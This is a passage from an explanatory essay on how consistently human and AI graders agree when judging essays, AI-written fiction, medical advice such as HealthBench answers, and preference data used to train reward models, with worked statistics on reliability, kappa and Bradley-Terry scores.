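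Here is an invented example. Suppose that real differences between writers have a variance of 4, that the luck of getting a topic that suits the writer adds another 4, and that each rater's error adds 2. Two raters who mark the same essay will correlate at (4 + 4) / 10, or 0.80, which most testing programs would be glad to have. As a measure of the writer, though, one rater's mark has a reliability of only 4/10:

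| Essays per writer | Raters per essay | Reliability as a measure of the writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 |

With these numbers, a second essay helps more than an unlimited supply of raters for the first one.

The topic is a source of error when grades are used to judge which student or AI system writes better, but not when they are used to judge whether a particular essay is good. One collection of AI fiction contains five stories by each of 12 language models, all written from the same prompt, so even flawless graders could show only which model did best on that prompt.

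### Does training narrow what graders measure?

Raters can agree on an essay's quality without knowing which features they are rewarding. Thompson notes in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* that English teachers consistently agree when they sort papers quickly by general impression, although researchers don't know which qualities decide the sorting. A rubric lists the qualities that count, but critics object that raters then stop rewarding anything else. For example, if a rubric gives credit for stating the thesis in the first paragraph, raters agree more because this is easy to check, but an essay that builds slowly toward a surprising conclusion loses marks.

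Much of this criticism is aimed at the 1961 study. Haswell reports that Bob Broad, another writing scholar, accused it of having "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing, and admits to having made similar criticisms. Critics regard its five factors as precursors of rubrics that restrict both student writers and their readers.

Another ETS study, *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level* (Huddleston, 1952), concluded that measurable "ability to write" was no more than verbal ability, because essay questions did not detectably measure anything else. If that were true, a testing program could drop the essay and lose nothing. But a lot of random error in essay grades would hide a separate writing skill if there were one, and Huddleston drew the conclusion only in "the light of present knowledge".

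Haswell defends Diederich by arguing that the rubric he later built from the five factors, with eight criteria on five-point scales, was meant to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, not to reduce a paper to a single score. A more basic reply from testing practice is that a candidate's grade shouldn't depend on who marked the paper. *Assessing Writing Constructs* (2017) reports the argument that reliability is a means to fairness and validity, and the complaint that test makers have paid less attention to writing teachers than writing teachers have paid to them.

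Both sides can be right, because a grade that depends on chance is unfair, but making grades consistent doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. Rhead and colleagues also warn that an exam board could easily improve its consistency figures by checking examiners only on answers that are simple to mark. To find out whether training has narrowed what the marks measure, researchers would need to compare them with a judgment that the training didn't influence, such as how highly readers outside the testing program rate the same essays.

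### Workplace briefs written with AI

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with help from GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used a tool that made them specify their goals and plan the work. GPT-5.4 graded all the briefs on seven criteria, each from 1 to 4. Two people recruited online also graded each brief in a sample of 117.

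On the 107 briefs used for the comparison, the AI judge's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.66, but the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was only 0.46. The judge's scores were very consistent across runs. The average of its five runs had a reliability of 0.925, so more runs would hardly have brought its scores closer to the human ones.

The largest difference was in feasibility, meaning whether a brief set out a realistic way to carry out its proposal. On the first task, people rated the briefs written with the planning tool 1.2 points higher than the others. The AI judge found a difference of 0.004 points on the same briefs.

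Layout may explain part of this. The planning tool led to briefs with more visible headings. Because an early test showed that layout affected the AI judge's scores, the researchers removed the formatting from its copies, but the human graders saw the original formatting. Headings may have helped them find a real plan, or merely made a brief look as if it had one. In the second case, the graders shared a systematic error. Kewenig and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that the AI judge did not exaggerate the tool's benefits. That seems fair, but the human graders may have exaggerated them.

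### Expert and general readers of AI fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most informative comparison of how experts and general readers judge literary prose. Both groups judged the same kinds of excerpts under the same conditions. Expert writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The expert readers were 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, who also wrote the human passages but never judged their own. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Each reader saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without being told which was which, and chose the better-written one or the one closer to the author's style.

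The AI passages came in two versions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means training it further, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The percentages for the first version below follow from the published odds ratios:

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: chose AI | Kappa | Fine-tuned AI: chose AI | Kappa |
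|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Experts, style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| General readers, style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did on every question. At a kappa of 0.08, two general readers would choose the same passage about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. As a group, general readers still clearly preferred the prompted AI's writing, because even a slight shared leaning shows up over thousands of judgments. But the group's preference barely helps predict what any one reader will like.

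Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement among general readers because their tastes in literature vary. Careless clicking would also produce a low kappa. It could explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, since these readers chose the fine-tuned AI's passages 80 percent of the time when judging style. Showing people the same pair twice would help distinguish the two causes here too, because a reader with unusual taste would make the same choice again.

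The experts' agreement might come from spotting AI rather than from judging quality. An automatic detector identified 97 percent of the prompted AI's passages, and the more confident the detector was, the less the experts liked the passage. Clichés accounted for some of this effect. But the detector caught only 3 percent of the fine-tuned AI's passages, and on those pairs the experts' agreement about quality was higher, at 0.67. They evidently shared a standard that didn't depend on the usual signs of AI writing. (Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' agreement as having increased after fine-tuning, although their figure for style fell slightly.)

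The experts had all trained as writers in top American programs, and training produces agreement among novelists as it does among examiners, so their shared standard doesn't prove that they were right and the general readers wrong. The winner also depended on who graded, since experts preferred human writing to the prompted AI's and general readers preferred the AI's. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are little evidence of how the systems of late 2026 would do, but the split between the groups is still evidence that the two kinds of reader judge writing differently.

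Other researchers have responded by recruiting both experts and general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 28 expert writers and 131 lay judges because experts do not always represent the people who buy books. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short fiction in Spanish, also found that the groups diverged, and recommends combining them. It seems better to report their results separately, because a combined average may not describe either group. For example, if experts choose the AI passage 27 percent of the time and general readers 57 percent, the average is 42 percent.

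### Different tastes or different texts

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that readers who disagree about AI fiction value different things, and that researchers shouldn't treat the disagreement as noise. They combined five datasets covering 1,471 texts and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two texts that person would prefer from 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most to the predictions.

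Two groups emerged, although the method had no information about anyone's expertise. One was mostly lay readers, who favored rich but readable language. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, who gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm and emotional tone. Literature students were in both groups.

The datasets differed in more than their readers, however. For four of them, Marco and colleagues list how often readers favored the AI texts:

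| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | AI favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| 10 literature students | 5 short stories | 12 language models | 23% |
| 6 literary critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2% |

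The critics compared AI writing with much better human writing than the business students did, so taste alone can't explain the drop from 58 to 2 percent. The same problem affects the two groups of readers, because each person judged texts from only one dataset, and the features that predict someone's choices depend partly on how those texts differ. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is stronger evidence that experts and lay readers have different preferences, because both groups judged passages written for the same task.

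If experts do share a standard for fiction, a rubric might pass it on to other graders. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with AI models. One model labeled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the texts and labels and wrote an instruction to reproduce the labels. The first model then applied that instruction to new texts, and the researchers measured how well the resulting labels matched those based on the original concept.

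The models could convey concepts that depend on a small part of the text, such as the surprise ending. They had more trouble with the coherence of a story's imagined world, though larger models may manage it. For concepts like "comic voice", the projections leveled off, which suggests that larger models won't be enough. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76 percent of the concepts the models struggled with, so Spangher and colleagues conclude that the limits lie in the models rather than the concepts. Human graders can therefore share a standard for comic voice even when an AI judge can't learn it from a written rubric.

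## Health advice

Health advice can be plainly wrong, for example if it recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. It also has to suit the patient, but the question may not mention their age, other illnesses or medicines, and the grader can't ask. Researchers usually ask doctors to grade the advice because other readers could miss a dangerous mistake, but doctors often disagree with each other.

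### How physicians grade answers in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests AI systems on 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer might gain points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and lose points for recommending a drug that the user is allergic to. HealthBench uses the model GPT-4.1 to check whether the answer meets each criterion.

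OpenAI checked its model grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. Each physician read an answer and a criterion, then marked whether the answer met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75 percent of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often.

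Borgohain and Mariathas then analyzed all 60,896 of these verdicts, which came from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94 percent of the cases have exactly two verdicts. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases, so two physicians gave the same verdict about 77.5 percent of the time.

The 77.5 percent agreement is above the range of 55 to 75 percent, probably because the lower figures come from a stricter measure. On macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. The weighting matters because physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met. Two people who gave random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65 percent of the time, so 77.5 percent agreement amounts to a kappa of only about 0.36. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes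 a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that a judge that always answered "met", and so never caught an unmet criterion, would match 85.2 percent of the verdicts on which physicians agreed.

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of 911 criteria. The rate of agreement was similar, but kappa was higher, at 0.512, because the physicians' verdicts were more evenly divided between "met" and "not met". When each physician's verdicts were added up into a score for the whole answer, the two scores still differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where full marks are 1.

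### What the disagreement consists of

Borgohain and Mariathas modeled each verdict as the sum of an overall average, the physician's leniency, how easy the criterion is to meet, and a remainder. They then estimated how much of the variance in verdicts came from each:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

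Physicians differ little in leniency. By these figures, a typical physician's approval rate is about 7 percentage points from the average, compared with about 17 points for a typical criterion.

The remainder includes two kinds of inconsistency, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Pattern noise is a physician's individual reaction to a particular case. For example, a physician whose patient once ignored a mild warning may fail any answer that isn't blunt. Occasion noise is the chance that the same physician would grade the same answer differently on another day.

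Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the whole remainder to these two kinds of noise. However, their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder must also include real differences between answers, such as when one answer mentions the ambulance and another doesn't. The split rate gives a rough idea of how large these differences are. If two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5 percent of the time, the variance within a case is half of that:

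variance within a case = 0.225 / 2 = 0.1125

This is about 62 percent of the total variance of 0.1807. Subtracting 2.4 percent for leniency leaves about 60 percent for pattern and occasion noise together. The other 22 percent comes from differences between answers that physicians agree about, so it isn't disagreement.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate pattern noise, which comes from a physician's settled views, from occasion noise, such as a lapse on a tired day. The grades from the 1961 essay readers have the same limitation. If most of the noise is pattern noise, it would be worth finding out what the physicians' views are, but occasion noise doesn't reflect a stable view.

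Pathologists have done the missing experiment, judging the same cases twice. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-examined the same breast tissue after six months repeated their own diagnosis 92 percent of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53 percent of the time for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise, or one person's inconsistency over time, could make up 20 to 40 percent of the remainder in HealthBench. Their estimate is little more than a guess, because atypia is unusually hard to diagnose and reading a slide is a different task from grading an answer.

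### What predicts a split

Medical specialty predicted very little about whether physicians disagreed on a case, so sorting claims about oversight by subject may mislead. Physicians disagreed on 20.8 percent of cases in family medicine, 24.1 percent in emergency medicine and 25.0 percent in ophthalmology. Rates varied somewhat across the 26 specialties as a whole, but none of 300 pairwise comparisons was statistically significant. Physicians also seemed to disagree just as often when they graded within their own specialty, but this evidence is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

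The text of a case was no better at predicting whether physicians would disagree. A statistical model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion had an AUC of 0.58. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen split case a higher risk of disagreement than a randomly chosen unanimous one, so 0.5 is chance. Predictions from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.485. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

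Physicians disagree more often about answers of middling quality than about clearly good or bad ones. This is partly true by definition, since Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by how many physicians passed the answer, and there is no disagreement about an answer that every physician passes. When they left out the verdict being predicted, quality still had an effect, but it explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

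The most useful predictor was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty. "Reducible" uncertainty means the user left out relevant facts or wrote something ambiguous. "Irreducible" uncertainty means medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
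| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are the probability of a split divided by the probability of agreement. They are 0.39 (0.28 / 0.72) for cases with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 (0.132 / 0.868) for cases with no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. For irreducible uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

Physicians agree as often when medicine has no clear answer as when it does, probably because they were judging whether an answer met a criterion rather than which treatment was best. Two physicians who don't know whether a supplement works can easily agree that the answer should have admitted this. Missing information about the patient can cause disagreement. If the user hasn't mentioned being pregnant or taking other medicines, each physician has to imagine the patient, and they may imagine different people.

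However, the published comparison doesn't control for the criterion being graded. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30 percent of cases, when the criterion was about asking the user for more context. If conversations with missing facts tend to be graded on such criteria, the criteria may explain some of the effect.

### Is the limit on agreement structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural". Their main reason is that no predictor explained much of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing information accounted for about 3 percent of it, and the criterion for 4 to 7 percent.

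Small percentages are expected here, though, because whether two physicians split depends partly on chance. Suppose physicians are evenly divided on some cases and unanimous on the rest. Two physicians chosen at random will still agree on half of the divided cases. To produce the observed split rate, 45 percent of cases would have to be divided, and knowing exactly which ones would explain only about 35 percent of the variation in splits. Three percent is still small compared with 35 percent, but comparing it with 100 percent understates it.

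A predictor that explains 3 percent of the variation can still account for many of the splits. Physicians split on 19.2 percent of the cases in the table above. If they had split on cases with missing information only as often as on the rest, the rate would have been 13.3 percent, almost a third lower. This assumes that the missing information causes the splits. Nobody has tested that by adding the missing facts and having physicians grade the answers again.

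Most of the disagreements between physicians are unexplained, but that doesn't mean they couldn't be prevented. Some may be simple oversights, like most of the disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus. The HealthBench data record only "met" or "not met", so we can't tell whether a physician who passed a bad answer had a reason or overlooked a sentence.

### Diagnosis in ordinary medicine

Doctors also disagree when no AI is involved. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings of breast biopsies with reference diagnoses from a panel of three experts. The readings matched the reference 75.3 percent of the time. Agreement was 96 percent for invasive cancer but 48 percent for atypia.

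These figures measure agreement with a panel, and two ordinary pathologists may agree with each other less often than with the panel. The experts' own independent diagnoses were unanimous in 75 percent of cases, according to HealthDay's *Accuracy high for pathologists interpreting breast biopsy* (2015).

Shared criteria seem to help graders agree on borderline samples, as they did with code changes. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* lists several small studies of such samples. In one, five pathologists were not unanimous on any sample. In another, six pathologists who had first learned a standard set of criteria were unanimous on 58 percent of samples. The studies used different slides, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

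Psychiatrists have no tissue slide to examine when they make a diagnosis. In the field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, clinicians separately assessed the same patients. Borgohain and Mariathas note that agreement on 23 diagnoses ranged from very good to unacceptable, and that the kappa for major depression was only 0.28, although the manual lists specific criteria for it. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients described their symptoms differently to different clinicians.

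HealthBench's kappa of about 0.36 therefore isn't unusual by medical standards. It is slightly above the figure for depression, though the comparison is rough because the depression figure measures agreement about a patient's illness, while HealthBench's measures agreement about a written answer.

### A model that matches physicians better than their colleagues do

*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B as a grader on the HealthBench verdicts. Its macro F1 against individual physicians' verdicts was 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. OpenAI earlier reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got almost the same result, 0.707, on a sample of 3,000 cases.

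Gemma's verdict on one of these criteria predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician's does. That can happen just because a model makes fewer random errors than a person. The result doesn't show that Gemma is right more often, because the test has no standard of correctness apart from the physicians' verdicts.

The result also depends on the cases. *JHealthBench-L* compared model graders with physicians on 412 of the original HealthBench cases, and the physicians scored higher, at 0.728 against 0.667 to 0.674. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), model judges scored 3 to 14 points below physicians. But whenever two physicians graded a case in that sample, they agreed, so the physicians were bound to do well. Even then, the differences could have been due to chance.

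Two graders can match physicians about equally well and still give different scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model scored 53.0 percent on HealthBench when OpenAI graded it with GPT-4.1. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran the same model and graded its answers with Gemma, which gave a score of 59.9 percent. When Qwen3-30B-A3B graded those same answers, the score was 69.3 percent. One reason may be that physicians checked the graders only on the 34 consensus criteria, while most of the benchmark's criteria were each written for a single conversation. Such conversation-specific criteria made up 85 percent of the 41,180 that *Does the Citation Matter?* used to grade Google's AI-written search summaries.

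Models don't match physicians equally well on every clinical task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected physicians' scores from earlier studies and had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score the same responses with the same rubrics:

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
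| Grey Matters: how to manage a patient | 95% | 84% |
| Diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% |
| Emergency patients at a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% |
| NEJM Healer: reasoning about practice cases | 77% | 82% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% |

The rubrics have different scales, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The landmark cases are graded on a 19-point rubric, which leaves more room for small differences. For the journal's puzzles, a grader mainly has to check whether the AI listed a diagnosis that is already known. No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and a good result on one task did little to predict the result on another. Gemini agreed with physicians on 68 percent of the landmark cases, while GPT-5 and Claude agreed with them on only about 30 percent.

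Agreement is lower when clinicians have to choose the better of two answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues analyzed 1,325 pairs of AI answers that at least two clinicians had compared. The clinicians agreed unanimously on only 576 pairs, or 43 percent, and the kappa between two clinicians was 0.223. Even on those 576 pairs, they often disagreed about particular qualities. Kappa was 0.615 for which answer better fitted the clinical setting, but 0.306 for which was safer.

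### Diet and mental health advice

Dietitians and psychologists agreed with their peers more often in a smaller study. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten of each for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Each group read 25 questions from its own field and chose the better of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by the weaker GPT-3.5. The dietitians agreed with one another 75 percent of the time and the psychologists 72 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

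GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with the dietitians 64 percent of the time and the psychologists 60 percent. Both figures rose by 4 points when the researchers told it to act as an expert, but with 25 questions, that is a difference of one question. The written explanations, which are more informative, show that the experts often objected to harmful advice that the judge had not mentioned. One psychologist called an answer "harmful" because it told the user what illness they probably had based on two vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current judges, but the experts' rate of agreement with one another doesn't depend on the judge.

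Psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by GPT-5 and three other models to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of each point, and practiced together for 90 minutes beforehand. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, so at most 30 percent of the variance in ratings on any scale came from differences between the replies.

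The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The second psychiatrist's average was 1.7 points higher. The two were applying different standards, since careless reading can't explain such a regular pattern.

In interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was usually satisfied if it couldn't. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not seek help. The strictest wanted replies to take account of the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that no psychiatrist holds. The interviews support this, but the researchers chose the three for their different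 backgrounds, so the study can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists. The correlations may also be low partly because the replies were similar in quality, which would leave raters little to distinguish.

Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous topics. On a five-point scale, their ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 points for replies about ADHD. Greater disagreement on dangerous topics is worrying, but the 0.14-point gap is small compared with the differences between the psychiatrists.

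Averaging ratings from more experts can make some measures reliable but still leave others unreliable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counseling sessions in Japanese on four measures. On the most reliable measure, the intraclass correlation was 0.26 for a single expert and would be 0.84 for an average of 15. On the least reliable, it was 0.03 for a single expert and would be only 0.30 for an average of 15.

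Narrowing the question can improve grading more than adding graders. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a rubric for judging whether an AI system handles conversations about mental health safely. Its developers narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. Practicing clinicians trained with the rubric then reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on simulated conversations. Clinicians can therefore grade mental health safety consistently, at least once they have settled what counts as safe, but this consistency doesn't show that their standard is correct.

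The same people grading the same replies can agree much more on one question than on another. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged AI models' replies to users whose delusions grew worse over many days. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.761 on how far the model had recognized the problem, 0.350 on emotional support, and 0.171 on whether the reply referred the user to professional help. One rater found a referral in 38 percent of the replies and another in only 6 percent, even though that question sounds the most factual of the three.

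## Everyday requests: which of two answers is better

People mostly ask AI systems for less specialized things, such as a packing list for a week in Norway, an explanation of inflation, or a polite message to a noisy neighbor. These requests rarely have an answer key, and a grader would struggle to say whether a message to a neighbor deserves 6 points or 7. Developers therefore usually show graders two answers and ask which is better. Researchers call these choices preference data.

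### How choices become a score

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on such choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs and is quicker than judging each pair separately. The contractors had not written most of the requests, so they had to infer what the user wanted.

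For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They also rated how strongly they preferred the reply they picked, and Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and kept no ties.

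In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the choice of rating scale changes the data. A five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle lets graders decline to choose, while an eight-point scale has no middle option, so they have to favor one answer.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns the choices into scores. It gives each answer a single number, such that:

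probability of preferring A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Only the difference between the scores matters, and the odds of preferring A to B are e raised to that difference. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B. The odds are 1.5, so A's score is ln 1.5, or 0.41, higher than B's. If 75 percent prefer B to a third answer, C, the odds are 3 and B's score is 1.10 higher than C's. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 1.10 and A's is 1.50. The model then predicts odds of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 for A over C, or 82 percent, although nobody compared the two.

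Developers train the reward model to produce such scores from an answer's text, adjusting it until its scores make the graders' recorded choices as likely as possible.

### What a 60–40 split means

Answer A's score can be 0.41 higher than answer B's for very different reasons, and the scores don't show which one applies. Perhaps 60 percent of people firmly want A, a short recipe, and 40 percent firmly want B, a detailed one. Perhaps everyone leans slightly toward A and chooses inconsistently. Or perhaps A is correct, and 40 percent of the graders missed a mistake in B.

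If 60 percent of people prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer the other, two people chosen at random would agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Someone who always predicted the majority's favorite would be right about an individual's choice 60 percent of the time.

Training can turn this modest lead into a near certainty. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from its original behavior. If β is the weight of the penalty, a model trained perfectly on this objective ends up with:

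new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(difference in scores / β)

Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the share of graders who prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98 percent of the time and the 40 percent of people who prefer B would hardly ever get it.

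### How often graders agreed, 2019 to 2024

The early papers on this method reported agreement rates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) dealt mostly with summaries. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from writing to math.

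| Material | Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts (2019) | The paper's authors | 60% |
| Summaries (2020) | Hired graders | 72% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Graders who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Separate graders | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Researchers compared with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| MT-bench (2023), ties included | Mostly graduate students | 63% |
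| MT-bench (2023), ties left out | Mostly graduate students | 81% |

Graders choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time when picking between two answers, 33 percent when they could also call a tie, and 25 percent when they had four options. The 63 percent agreement for MT-bench is therefore a better result than Anthropic's 63 percent. Experts comparing professional work in GDPval agreed 71 percent of the time, in the same range as the InstructGPT graders.

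The two MT-bench figures come from the same votes on the opening questions. Based on the published counts, two graders gave the same verdict 63 percent of the time, one called a tie while the other preferred an answer 24 percent of the time, and they preferred different answers 13 percent of the time.

Agreement depends heavily on how different the answers are. In the 2020 work on summaries, researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time when the same model had written both summaries, and about 80 percent when they compared a weaker model's summary with a human one. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95 percent. Discussion helps people notice what they missed, but it can also lead them to defer to others. When MT-bench graders saw that GPT-4 had judged a pair differently, they were willing to change their choice in 34 percent of cases.

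These rates also limit how well a reward model can predict graders' choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their training graders' choices 72.4 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as those graders agreed with one another. The models may still have had room to improve, because the limit depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. A model that always chose the answer most graders preferred would match a single grader 72.6 percent of the time if graders were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, but about 84 percent of the time if every pair had the same split.

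A similar limit shows up in *RewardBench* (2024), a test of reward models. Most of its items have one answer that is better for a clear reason, such as working code against code with a bug. It also includes older sets of human preferences, which count half as much in the overall score because they are noisy and their tasks are poorly defined. None of the top 20 open models scored above 76 percent on those older sets. Six scored between 74 and 76, though their overall scores ranged from 77 to 89, and the best of the six got 97 percent on reasoning. The most likely reason for the plateau is disagreement in the human labels.

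### Facts, advice and contested topics

More recent figures suggest that agreement falls as questions move away from plain fact. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three senior PhD students judged 50 RewardBench items drawn from those that the best reward models most often got wrong. The paper reports 98 percent agreement, apparently between the students' majority verdict and the benchmark's label, so items that are hard for a model can be easy for a person who knows the subject.

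*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the leading reward models had by then passed 95 percent on the benchmark. It also warns that GPT-4's judgments had determined the right answer for some of the harder chat items. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences would have an unfair advantage on those items.

Longer factual work is harder to rank. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three PhD-level annotators ranked AI-written research reports and agreed 63 percent of the time at first and about 85 percent after discussion. Two readers may agree about every sentence in a report and still disagree about whether a missing topic is worse than a wrong date.

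Agreement was also weak on how an assistant should treat the person it is helping. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's agency, had 468 people recruited online rate 900 responses. Alpha between one person's ratings and the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the human average. In the cases they examined where o3 and the raters differed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and they suspected that the raters lacked knowledge or time. So at least some of this disagreement probably came from carelessness rather than a clash of values. Clinicians, who had the relevant knowledge, also agreed only weakly when choosing between two medical answers.

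The majority verdict on contested topics may be fragile, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they left out the most inconsistent annotators. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to the first benchmark, took a conservative approach to safety questions where users might disagree about what a model should do. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also makes a high safety score weak evidence of performance on the requests people argue over.

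None of these studies had the same people grade all three kinds of request, and they measured agreement in different ways, so they support only a rough ordering.

### The same answers in two formats

To find the source of disagreement, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people grade the same answers in two ways. They used 720 conversations from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harm, each with two possible replies. Two students from a group of 33 on a graduate computer science course graded each conversation. Each student rated both replies separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better reply or said that neither was better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

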